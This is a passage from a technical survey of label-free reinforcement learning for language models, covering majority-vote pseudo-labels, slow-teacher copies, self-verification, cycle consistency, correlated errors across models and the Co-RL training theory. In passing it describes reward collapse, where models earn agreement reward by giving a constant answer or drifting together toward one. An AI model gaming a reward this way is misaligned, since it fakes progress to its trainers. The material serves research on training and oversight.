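| Rewording, each version labelling the other | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow copy | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |

Before training, the model solved 72% of competition problems but only 28% of the easier word problems in GSM8K, most likely because it had trouble presenting its answers in the expected form. Every kind of training fixed that, so the large gains on GSM8K are probably not gains in reasoning.

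The rewording method beat plain voting by an average of 1.7 points across the four tests. Adding the reworded questions to the training set, with each version still labeled by a vote over its own answers, accounts for 1.1 of those points. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures are 2.0 and 1.2. So more than half of the gain came from more varied questions, and the rest came from the second opinion.

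The second opinion seemed to make training steadier on the 7,500 problems, where the accuracy of plain votes fell sharply after an early peak while the rewording runs stayed stable. On DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 problems, the rewording runs also collapsed. Zhang et al. suggest that these rewordings were too similar to the originals. They had another model score the changes, and on sentence complexity, for example, the rewordings differed from the originals by 9% in the smaller set and 4% in DAPO-14k. But DAPO-14k is also nearly twice as large, and its runs lasted 300 to 330 steps instead of 170 to 220. He et al. found that larger training sets and longer runs both made collapse more likely, so the similarity of the rewordings may not be the cause.

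### A slow copy of the model

The other main version of Co-rewarding leaves the question alone and takes the vote from the "teacher", the running average of the model's past weights. After step $k$, the teacher's weights are

$$\text{teacher}_k = \alpha_k\,\text{teacher}_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\text{student}_k$$

where the student is the model in training. The number $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to almost 1 over the run, which slows the teacher down. For a run of 320 steps, the formula gives a final teacher that is about 20% the untrained model, 55% the student from the first half of training and 25% the student from the second half.

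This teacher started from the same weights as the student and reads the same words, so if the student misreads the coat problem or treats the converse of Fermat's theorem as true, the teacher probably does too. The teacher helps with mistakes that training itself introduces. If the student starts answering 0 to every question, the teacher's votes still vary from question to question, so those answers get almost no reward.

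Zhang and colleagues measured how often the pseudo-labels were right while Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO-14k. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero with plain voting, stayed near 25% with a frozen teacher, and rose steadily with the slowly updated teacher. After training, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 61.3% on the same four mathematics tests with teacher updates and 58.5% without them.

A teacher that updates quickly picks up the student's errors, and one that never updates cannot supply better labels as the student improves. The published schedule avoids both problems for about 330 steps, or three passes through DAPO-14k. He and colleagues' most stable voting run also showed no obvious problems at that point and collapsed only after about 1,000 steps. The schedule almost freezes the teacher by the end, which may keep a longer run stable, but the labels would then stop improving.

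### Stability without higher accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report large advantages for the slow copy in some settings. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO-14k, it scored 91.9% on GSM8K with the slow copy and 64.1% with plain voting. In the paper that introduced Co-RL, Yang and colleagues ran both methods again, on the harder problems from the smaller competition set. They tested the results on three mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and one science benchmark. These are the averages:

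| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Slow copy | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.1 |

The slow copy did worse than plain voting on the two small models and slightly better on the two larger ones, and voting was 0.4 points ahead overall. Some of the differences come from coding, which neither method trained on. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21.1% to 15.4% with the slow copy and rose to 24.3% with voting. On mathematics alone, voting still had the higher average for three of the four models.

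The comparison leaves out the slow copy's main advantage. Plain voting on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late in training, so its 74.4% on MATH-500 probably comes from an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues likewise scored at least some of their voting runs before they collapsed. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, they also report scores from after the collapse, which were below 5% on all four mathematics tests.

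The slow copy's stability is useful in practice because anyone can use the last checkpoint, whereas finding the peak of a voting run takes an answer key. Stability is not evidence that the teacher has more information than the student, though, since a model that never updates is perfectly stable.

A smaller experiment separates the two effects. Zhang and colleagues trained models directly on the 83 AMC questions, without answers. He and colleagues' results suggest that collapse is unlikely on such a small set, so protection against it should be worth little. Average accuracy over 64 attempts per question was as follows:

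| Model | Majority vote | Rewording | Slow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.4 | 53.6 | 49.3 |

The slow copy was two to three points worse than plain voting, and rewording was one to two points better. We would expect this if rewording corrects a few slips and the slow copy mainly prevents collapse. However, the differences are small and come from only one benchmark.

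The collapse that the slow copy prevents is also fairly shallow. After voting collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's AMC score fell from 40.8% to 1.4%, but its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, hardly changed (53.0% to 52.8%). As in the earlier example of the constant answer 0, the damage was mostly confined to the final answer, which the mathematics grader reads from a box that other tasks do not use. In contrast, training on self-certainty reduced the CRUX score from 50.1% to 8.1%, because the model began producing repetitive text on every kind of task.

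### The model as its own judge

A model can also judge whether a finished answer is right. In the coat problem, the judge might check the answer of $20 by subtracting it from $90. That leaves $70, but the question gives $20, so the judge has a chance to notice the misreading.

Judging may even expose the misconception. If the judge repeats the solver's reasoning, it will find two points of zero slope and approve the answer 2. But it could also calculate the curve's height at $-1$, 0 and 1 and get 5, 0 and $-3$. The curve falls through 0, so it has no maximum or minimum there. A model can have a misconception and still be able to do a calculation that contradicts it. Asking the model to check the answer may trigger that calculation, which rewording the question rarely does.

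Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from judging its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers the model accepts} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and its check accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. About 71% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, a gap of 11 points. If the check had accepted 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would add nothing, even if the check's judgments were stated confidently.

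Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model check them in several ways. In one, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and used its probability for the word "Correct" as the score. In others, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score or a yes/no verdict. In another, it compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the task and the model:

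- On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly any check, although they solved some of the problems. With written reasoning and a score, larger models had a clear gap. As a share of the room left for improvement, it grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.
- On trivia questions, the gap was always below one point. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, but judging its answers hardly helped. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either.
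- On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it accepted were right. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one in principle, but the smaller models couldn't do even that reliably.

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers they had accepted and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. These are old models, and current ones probably check their work better, but this result gives no reason to expect a larger model to keep improving for more rounds.

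The gap closes partly because the remaining errors are harder to spot. In a separate test with a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers got stronger. The gap also closes because the model's answers become less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge rejects rare correct answers, so training removes them and the model settles on a wrong answer to some questions.

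Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to judging. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap predicted, because training had taught them to give answers in the required format. This is another reason to be careful with the GSM8K results above.

The checks' scores were weakly correlated, so an answer that passed one check could easily fail another. Combining checks widened the gap. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with the "Correct" probability, 2.8 points with written reasoning and a score, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both. For the 72B model, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single check and 3.7 points with three combined.

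This is some of the best evidence that one set of weights can provide more than one useful view. But the checks all share the same gaps in the model's knowledge. Different checks also tended to produce more similar gains in larger models, so combining checks may become less useful as models grow.

### Problems the model writes itself

Some systems also let models write the training problems. Yang and colleagues describe several such systems, including R-Zero, as generating their own curricula. In the simplest arrangement, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, answers them.

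If a model writes the problems it solves, it doesn't need a collection of questions, but it still has no second opinion on its answers. A newly written problem has no answer key, so the pseudo-label usually has to come from the solver's own votes. The solver learns nothing from problems it always gets right, so a good proposer should look for problems on which the solver's attempts disagree, and the votes are less reliable on those problems.

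Suppose a problem has only one plausible wrong answer, and the solver uses the majority answer from nine attempts as the pseudo-label. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If the proposer then finds a harder problem where each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 73% of the time. At 50%, the majority is right half the time. Unless the solver improves as fast as the problems get harder, the pseudo-labels get worse from round to round.

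Neither of our two mistakes would be detected. If the proposer and solver both treat the converse of Fermat's theorem as true, the proposer can keep writing problems about maxima and minima, and the solver will answer them confidently and wrongly. Because the solver's attempts agree, the proposer would treat these problems as easy and move on to others.

### Working backwards from the answer

Another way to test an answer is to see whether the model can recover the question from it. *Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learned to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. For each image, CycleGAN had to produce a translation that it could turn back into something close to the original.

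For a word problem, we can hide one of the numbers and have the model work it out from the answer. In the coat problem, we hide the $90 and keep the wrong answer of $20. The new question is "A shop reduced a coat to $20, and the customer saved $20. What was the original price?" A model that reads this correctly will answer $40, which doesn't match the hidden $90 and so reveals the error. If the model misreads "to" as "by" again, the question has no definite answer, and the model is unlikely to produce $90 by chance.

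The test doesn't work on the problem about the curve. Many functions have two maxima or minima, so nobody could recover $x^4-4x^3$ from the answer 2. Working backwards requires an answer that contains enough information to recover the question.

Even then, a model with a misconception can pass the round-trip test. In the earlier price problem, a model that thinks the 10% cut and the 10% rise cancel gives the original $200 as the final price. If we hide the original price and ask for it, the model again assumes the changes cancel and answers $200, which matches. A model that does the arithmetic correctly gets $198 and then recovers $200, so it passes too. The test measures whether the model's forward and backward reasoning are consistent, so it can't detect a false rule that the model applies in both directions.

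### Charts, tables and code

Guo and colleagues built CoCoEvolve, a system that uses three formats for the same data: a picture of a chart, a table of its numbers, and a program that draws it. If all three are correct, they should agree.

CoCoEvolve uses two models. One looks at a chart and writes a description, a table and a drawing program. The other sees only that description and table, and writes its own program. A computer runs both programs, and each model earns rewards for several things:

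- Its output has the required format.
- Both programs run, and their code is similar.
- The two charts they draw look alike.
- Its own chart looks like the original.

All of the second model's information about the chart comes from the first, so its output isn't independent evidence. Suppose a bar stands for 40 and the first model reads it as 60. The table will show 60, and both programs will draw a bar of 60. The error is now in all three formats, but the programs agree and the new charts match each other, so the outputs still receive the rewards for agreement.

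Only the comparison with the original picture can catch this error. Guo and colleagues include that comparison to stop the models from settling on outputs that agree with each other but are wrong. If some true tables are available, an optional mode gives the second model the true table for a share of the examples, so that it doesn't always build on the first model's mistakes.

Training without any labels raised the share of programs that ran more than it raised the ratings of the charts. With Qwen3-8B as the second model, the share of programs that ran rose from 82.8% to 98.2%, while another AI model's rating of the charts rose only from 40.1% to 44.8%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads the charts, the share rose from 78.5% to 92.6% and the rating from 38.6% to 41.9%. If a program that fails to run is rated zero, as the scores suggest, the average rating of the charts that did appear fell slightly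 in both cases. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from programs that no longer crashed, perhaps including many for difficult charts, and little from reading the data more accurately.

The same rewards were much more effective for choosing among finished outputs. Guo and colleagues sampled four candidates from each model without further training and kept the ones with the highest reward, which raised the rating for Qwen3-8B from 40.1% to 74.9%. These results combine the rewards for agreement with the comparison to the original picture, so they don't show how much agreement alone contributed.

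The comparison can catch misconceptions as well as slips. On a logarithmic axis, a bar that reaches halfway between 10 and 1,000 stands for 100. Both models might treat the axis as linear and read the bar as 505. But when their programs plot 505 on a logarithmic axis, the plotting software correctly draws the bar about 85% of the way up, so the new chart visibly differs from the original. Smaller errors are harder to catch, because a bar of 41 looks almost the same as a bar of 40.

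## How to tell whether two views are independent

A second view is useful only if it tends to go wrong on different problems from the first. Drawing a model's rollouts independently at random doesn't guarantee this, so it doesn't make them independent evidence about the right answer.

### Independent draws and independent evidence

Rollouts are independent once we fix the question and the model's weights. Co-training theory needs them to be independent given only the right answer, which is a stronger requirement. We can know the right answer without knowing how hard the question is for this model or which mistake the model tends to make on it, and both affect every rollout.

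Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a set of yes/no questions and 30% of the time on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Two rollouts on the same question are both wrong 1% of the time on the easy half and 49% of the time on the hard half, which averages 25%. If the rollouts were independent evidence, both would be wrong 16% of the time. One wrong rollout raises the chance that the next is wrong from 40% to 62.5%, because it suggests the question is hard.

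In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured both kinds of dependence in published records of repeated sampling. For two Llama-3 models on school and competition mathematics, the correlation in correctness between two attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. They then compared five separate sessions in which a smaller Llama model tried each MATH-500 problem 256 times. After accounting for differences between the problems, they found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007, so attempts at a given problem were almost independent and nearly all the dependence came from the problems themselves.

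Rollouts can therefore agree strongly and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) analysed data from 53 people on a graduate course who had sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA-Diamond, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them, even though each person had written their own prompts.

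Some of this confidence came from the order of the options. When Kaihua Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and a few of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong. Agreement still predicted correctness in every test, but only weakly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) also found that, for small models from two families, a vote among 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

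### Measuring shared error

The most direct measure is the joint error rate, the share of questions on which both views are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split it into two parts:

$$e_{12} = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

How often two views are both wrong depends on how often each is wrong and on $\rho$, the correlation between their errors. $\rho$ is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if the views are wrong on exactly the same questions. Two views that are each wrong on 20% of questions are both wrong on 4% if their errors are independent ($\rho$ = 0), 12% if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 20% if $\rho$ is 1.

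The joint error rate also counts questions on which the views give different wrong answers. Those errors are less dangerous because the disagreement is visible. A second measure, agreement when both are wrong, is how often the two wrong answers are the same. On a four-option question, two answers chosen at random from the three wrong options match a third of the time. If the answer can be any number, wrong answers should almost never match by chance, so identical ones point to a common cause.

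More accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right, so comparing models of different ability requires a correction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a chance-adjusted measure of error similarity:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions should both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.31. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so it also reflects their confidence.

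For a whole panel of voters, researchers often report the effective number of votes. If $n$ votes have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 64 votes count as 1.97. Raising the number to 1,024 brings the count to 1.998, and it can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

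Bay and Yearick point out that this formula is exact for estimating a model's average accuracy but doesn't predict how well a vote will do. In the MATH-500 records, the correlation was 0.40, so by the formula 256 attempts were equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones. Yet voting raised accuracy from about 27% to 45%. The model gave the right answer in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but on many others the right answer still got the most votes because the wrong answers were scattered. Voting accuracy stopped improving after about 64 attempts, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct attempt among the 256.

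When there are only two possible answers, all wrong votes go to the same one, so correlation directly limits how much voting can help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each predictor's answer as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the predictors share. If the predictors are 80% accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that the majority will be wrong at least about 12% of the time, however many predictors vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme real case in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on stocks. With independent errors, their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. But the correlation was 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

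### Why agreement can't reveal copying

All the error measures above require the right answers, and a label-free run sees only agreement. Take two predictors that each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and the earlier formula correctly turns this into an error rate of 20%. Now let the second predictor copy the first on a random half of the questions. Its accuracy is still 80%, but agreement rises to 84%, halfway between 68% and 100%. The formula then gives

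$$1-2e = \sqrt{2(0.84)-1} \approx 0.825, \qquad e \approx 8.8\%$$

| Answers copied | Agreement | Both wrong | Error rate from the formula | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Half | 84% | 12% | 8.8% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Two independent predictors with an error rate of 8.8% would also agree on 84% of questions, so we can't find out which pair we have by collecting more unlabeled questions. Still, whenever two predictors disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so 16% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 8%. The agreement rate sets no useful upper limit on it.

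The formula can be very misleading in practice. In the tic-tac-toe experiment described earlier, it would have given an error rate that fell from 11% to 4% during co-training, but the two learners' actual error rate stayed above 42%.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions then prove a joint error rate of at least 6%, and no method that uses only the accepted and rejected statements can prove a higher rate.

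The other four errors look just like correct answers, because both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge statements using the models' internal activity. Some of these probes had trained on both statements of each pair and so seldom contradicted themselves. For these, contradictions exposed as few as 5% of the shared errors. In label-free training, a reward for consistency could therefore remove the contradictions and leave the mistakes. For example, a model that consistently treats the converse of Fermat's theorem as true would pass a consistency check despite being wrong.

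### What three or more views can identify

With three predictors, the formula given earlier recovers three separate error rates from three agreement rates. This uses all three equations to find the three unknowns, so none is left to test the assumption of independence. Suppose we add a third, independent predictor to the half-copying pair, also with 80% accuracy. It agrees with each of the others on 68% of questions. The formula then gives each predictor in the copying pair an error rate of 8.8% and the independent predictor an error rate of 28.2%. All three are actually wrong 20% of the time, so copying makes the pair look more accurate than it is and the independent predictor look less accurate.

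A fourth predictor would expose this. If all four make independent errors, their agreement rates must satisfy

$$(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1) = (2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1)$$

With the copying pair and two independent predictors, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.13, so some of the errors are dependent.

This test fails if all the views depend on the same hidden belief. Suppose a model has a settled belief about each yes/no question, the belief is right 80% of the time, and each rollout reports it with 95% reliability. The rollouts are independent given the belief, so they pass every test of independence, however many we draw. The formula gives an error rate of 5%, which is how often a rollout misreports the model's belief. The rollouts' true error rate is 23%.

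*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) proves a general version of the three-view result. Three views that are independent given the label are enough to recover a classifier's error on any fixed list of classes, up to a relabeling of the classes. Two views can't determine the error exactly. The new data may be very different from the training data, and the number of unlabeled examples required doesn't grow with the size of the model. But the views must carry information about the label, because agreement among three random guessers reveals nothing even though the guessers are independent.

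The method also works under a weaker independence condition. There are several ways to write the digit 4, so different parts of the image are related even when we know that the digit is a 4. The views only need to be independent given both the digit and the way of writing it, as long as each view carries enough information to tell the ways of writing apart and each way of writing belongs to only one digit. A model's hidden belief doesn't meet the last condition, because the same belief can go with a right answer on one question and a wrong one on another.

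Platanios and colleagues tried to estimate error rates without assuming independence. For $N$ predictors, there are $2^N-1$ unknown error rates, one for each predictor and each combination of predictors, but only $2^N-N-1$ agreement rates. Because there are $N$ fewer equations than unknowns, many sets of error rates fit the data, so their more flexible method has to select the set with the most independent errors.

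The method did well on NELL. A harder test used brain scans of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, and each classifier had to decide which of two passages a scan matched. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 11.0 percentage points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight. The method's weakness is that its preference for independence is optimistic. If we assume equal error rates for the half-copying pair, the method would again estimate 8.8%, because that explanation requires no dependence.

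### How often language models share mistakes

Measurements with answer keys show that even models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the other, HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

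Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were both more accurate. On HELM, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

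Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their chance-adjusted measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also showed that similarity matters for training. In each of 12 pairs of models, a smaller model learned a task from true labels, then produced labels to train a larger one. Averaged over 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike, and this link was weaker but still present after controlling for their difference in accuracy.

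Panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the correct one. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges.

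*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The newest models in these studies appear in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their judges had to choose the better of two responses. These are the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference choice for each pair:

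| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies had the most correlated errors. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the answers they agree on are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with under 1% if their errors were independent. Adding the weaker models more than doubled the effective number of votes but made the majority vote less accurate, so a high effective count isn't a goal in itself.

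Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the trend with capability. When a reference answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and this matters more when the models make few errors of their own. Suppose two judges each err on 4% of pairs, independently, and 4% of the reference choices are wrong. Both judges will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference choices hardly changed the correlation among their small open models, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so they are a poor test of this. Bad labels can't account for everything, since Kaihua Ding saw majority answers change when only the order of the options did, but they probably make the published correlations for the most accurate models too high.

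Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly. For one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of this joint error rate, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is.

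Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong. In one case, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and each model fails alone on a different one of the remaining quarters. In another case, exactly two models fail on each of three quarters, with a different pair each time, and none fail on the last quarter. The pairwise correlations between errors are zero in both cases, but the three models never all fail together in the second.

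Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500 (5.2%), more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted.

### What a small labeled audit can establish

The most reliable way to find shared errors is to check a random sample of questions against trusted answers. This measures the joint error rate directly, without assuming the views are independent. The sample has to include questions on which the views agree, because the shared errors are among them. Experts who check only the disagreements will miss these errors.

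If we audit 200 yes/no questions for the half-copying pair, we should find about 24 on which both predictors are wrong. Independent predictors with the same accuracy would both be wrong on about 8. With 24 joint errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for the joint error rate runs from roughly 8% to 17%, which clearly excludes the 4% expected under independence. With 50 questions and 6 joint errors, the interval would run from about 5% to 24%, which barely excludes 4%.

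The same audit shows how accurate the pseudo-labels are. The pair agrees on about 168 of the 200 questions, and about 144 (86%) of those answers are right. This is better than the 80% for one predictor alone but well short of the 94% that independent predictors would reach. Proving very high accuracy takes more labels. If 100 agreed answers contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

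An audit can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the accuracy of any combination of models, because no vote can be right when every model is wrong. From the 17 joint failures in 330 problems, Chen calculates that the true rate of joint failure is probably at least 3%, so no method that chooses among the 67 models' answers is likely to exceed 97% accuracy on problems of this kind.

Knowing about the shared errors doesn't remove them. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the nine judges. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labeled examples from each of eight datasets of factual claims to choose among voting rules, and ended up with an ordinary majority vote every time.

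An audit is also valid only for the kind of questions it sampled. Gorbett and colleagues used labeled examples to train a detector of shared errors. Given one shared error and one correct answer that two models agreed on, the detector ranked the error more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% on new ones. The results of an audit on school mathematics may therefore apply poorly to research problems, where trusted answers are hardest to get.

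Training also changes the views, so an audit of the original model doesn't establish that the pseudo-labels are reliable several hundred steps later. Repeating the audit with the same questions at later checkpoints would show whether joint errors are rising as disagreement falls, provided those questions stay out of the training set.

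## Separately trained models as views

A second view can also come from a model with its own weights. Updating one model leaves the other unchanged, so a mistake that one learns in training does not automatically appear in the other. Co-RL, introduced earlier, trains two or more such models together without labels.

### How Co-RL works

In each training step, both models attempt the same batch of questions separately. In the language-model experiments, each makes 12 attempts per question. Each model's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then updates each model on its own attempts. The models exchange only these pseudo-labels. With three models, Yang and colleagues use a ring, in which each model gets its pseudo-labels from the one before it.

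In the earlier problem about the $200 price, the right answer is $198. Suppose five of model A's eight attempts give 200, two give 198 and one gives 180, while six of model B's give 198 and two give 200. B's vote makes 198 the pseudo-label for A, so A's two correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73, as they would with an answer key. But A's vote makes 200 the pseudo-label for B, so B's two wrong attempts also get +1.73 and its six correct ones get −0.58, which pushes B toward the wrong answer.

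### Which model's answer wins

To find out where this leads, Yang and colleagues analyzed a single question. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the two models answer it correctly. In a simplified version of GRPO, these change at the rates

$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\big(2V(p_B)-1\big), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\big(2V(p_A)-1\big)$$

Here $V(p)$ is the chance that a majority vote is right when each attempt is right with probability $p$. The factor $q(p)$ is always positive, is largest at $p = 1/2$, and shrinks toward zero as a model becomes certain, since near-unanimous attempts give little training signal. B's vote therefore determines the direction in which A moves, while A's speed depends mostly on its own uncertainty.

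Both models provably converge to the right answer if $p_A + p_B$ starts above 1, and to the wrong answer if it starts below 1. A model that trains on its own votes succeeds only if its probability of giving the right answer starts above 1/2.

| Initial probabilities | Sum | Each trained on its own votes | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.1 | First right, second wrong | Both right |
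| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.9 | First right, second wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | Both right | Both right |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

In the first case, each model initially moves toward the other's answer. The second model is less certain than the first, so it moves nearly three times as fast. With 12 attempts per question, the equations imply that the first model has fallen only from 0.9 to about 0.83 by the time the second reaches 0.5. After that, both votes favor the right answer, and both models improve.

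In the second case, the first model is the less certain one. It drops to 0.5 while the second model has risen only from 0.2 to about 0.27, and from then on both votes favor the wrong answer. The first model would have learned the right answer if it had trained without the second.

When the two models are identical, the condition $p_A + p_B > 1$ becomes $p > 1/2$. This is the same condition as for training a model on its own votes, so in this theory a second copy of the model adds nothing.

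When one model leans toward the right answer and the other toward the wrong one, joint training settles on the more confident model's answer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the two models' probabilities of answering correctly are 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions and 0.2 and 0.9 on the other half, so each starts with an average accuracy of 55%. Separate training would leave both at 50%, and joint training would take both to 100%. With 0.7 in place of 0.9, separate training would still leave both at 50%, but joint training would take both to 0%.

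Joint training enlarges the set of starting points from which both models succeed, from a quarter of all possible pairs of probabilities to half. But the set from which both models fail grows by the same amount, so average accuracy would not change if all pairs were equally likely. Joint training helps only if a model that is right tends to be surer than a partner that is wrong. This seems likely for many mathematics problems, but a misconception can make a model very sure of a wrong answer.

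The theory also simplifies by assuming that both models learn at the same rate and that all wrong answers are the same answer. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both missed about 37% of 500 competition problems, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 2.4%. If B's majority answer is 180 and none of A's attempts end in 180, all of A's attempts earn zero and that question does not change A. The right answer can also win a vote with less than half the attempts, as it often did in Bay and Yearick's records.

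Other assumptions are too optimistic. Like the sharpening theorem, this theory treats each question separately, so it can't describe models drifting toward the same answer to every question. Two models could drift this way together, since each would earn full reward for matching the other's constant answer.

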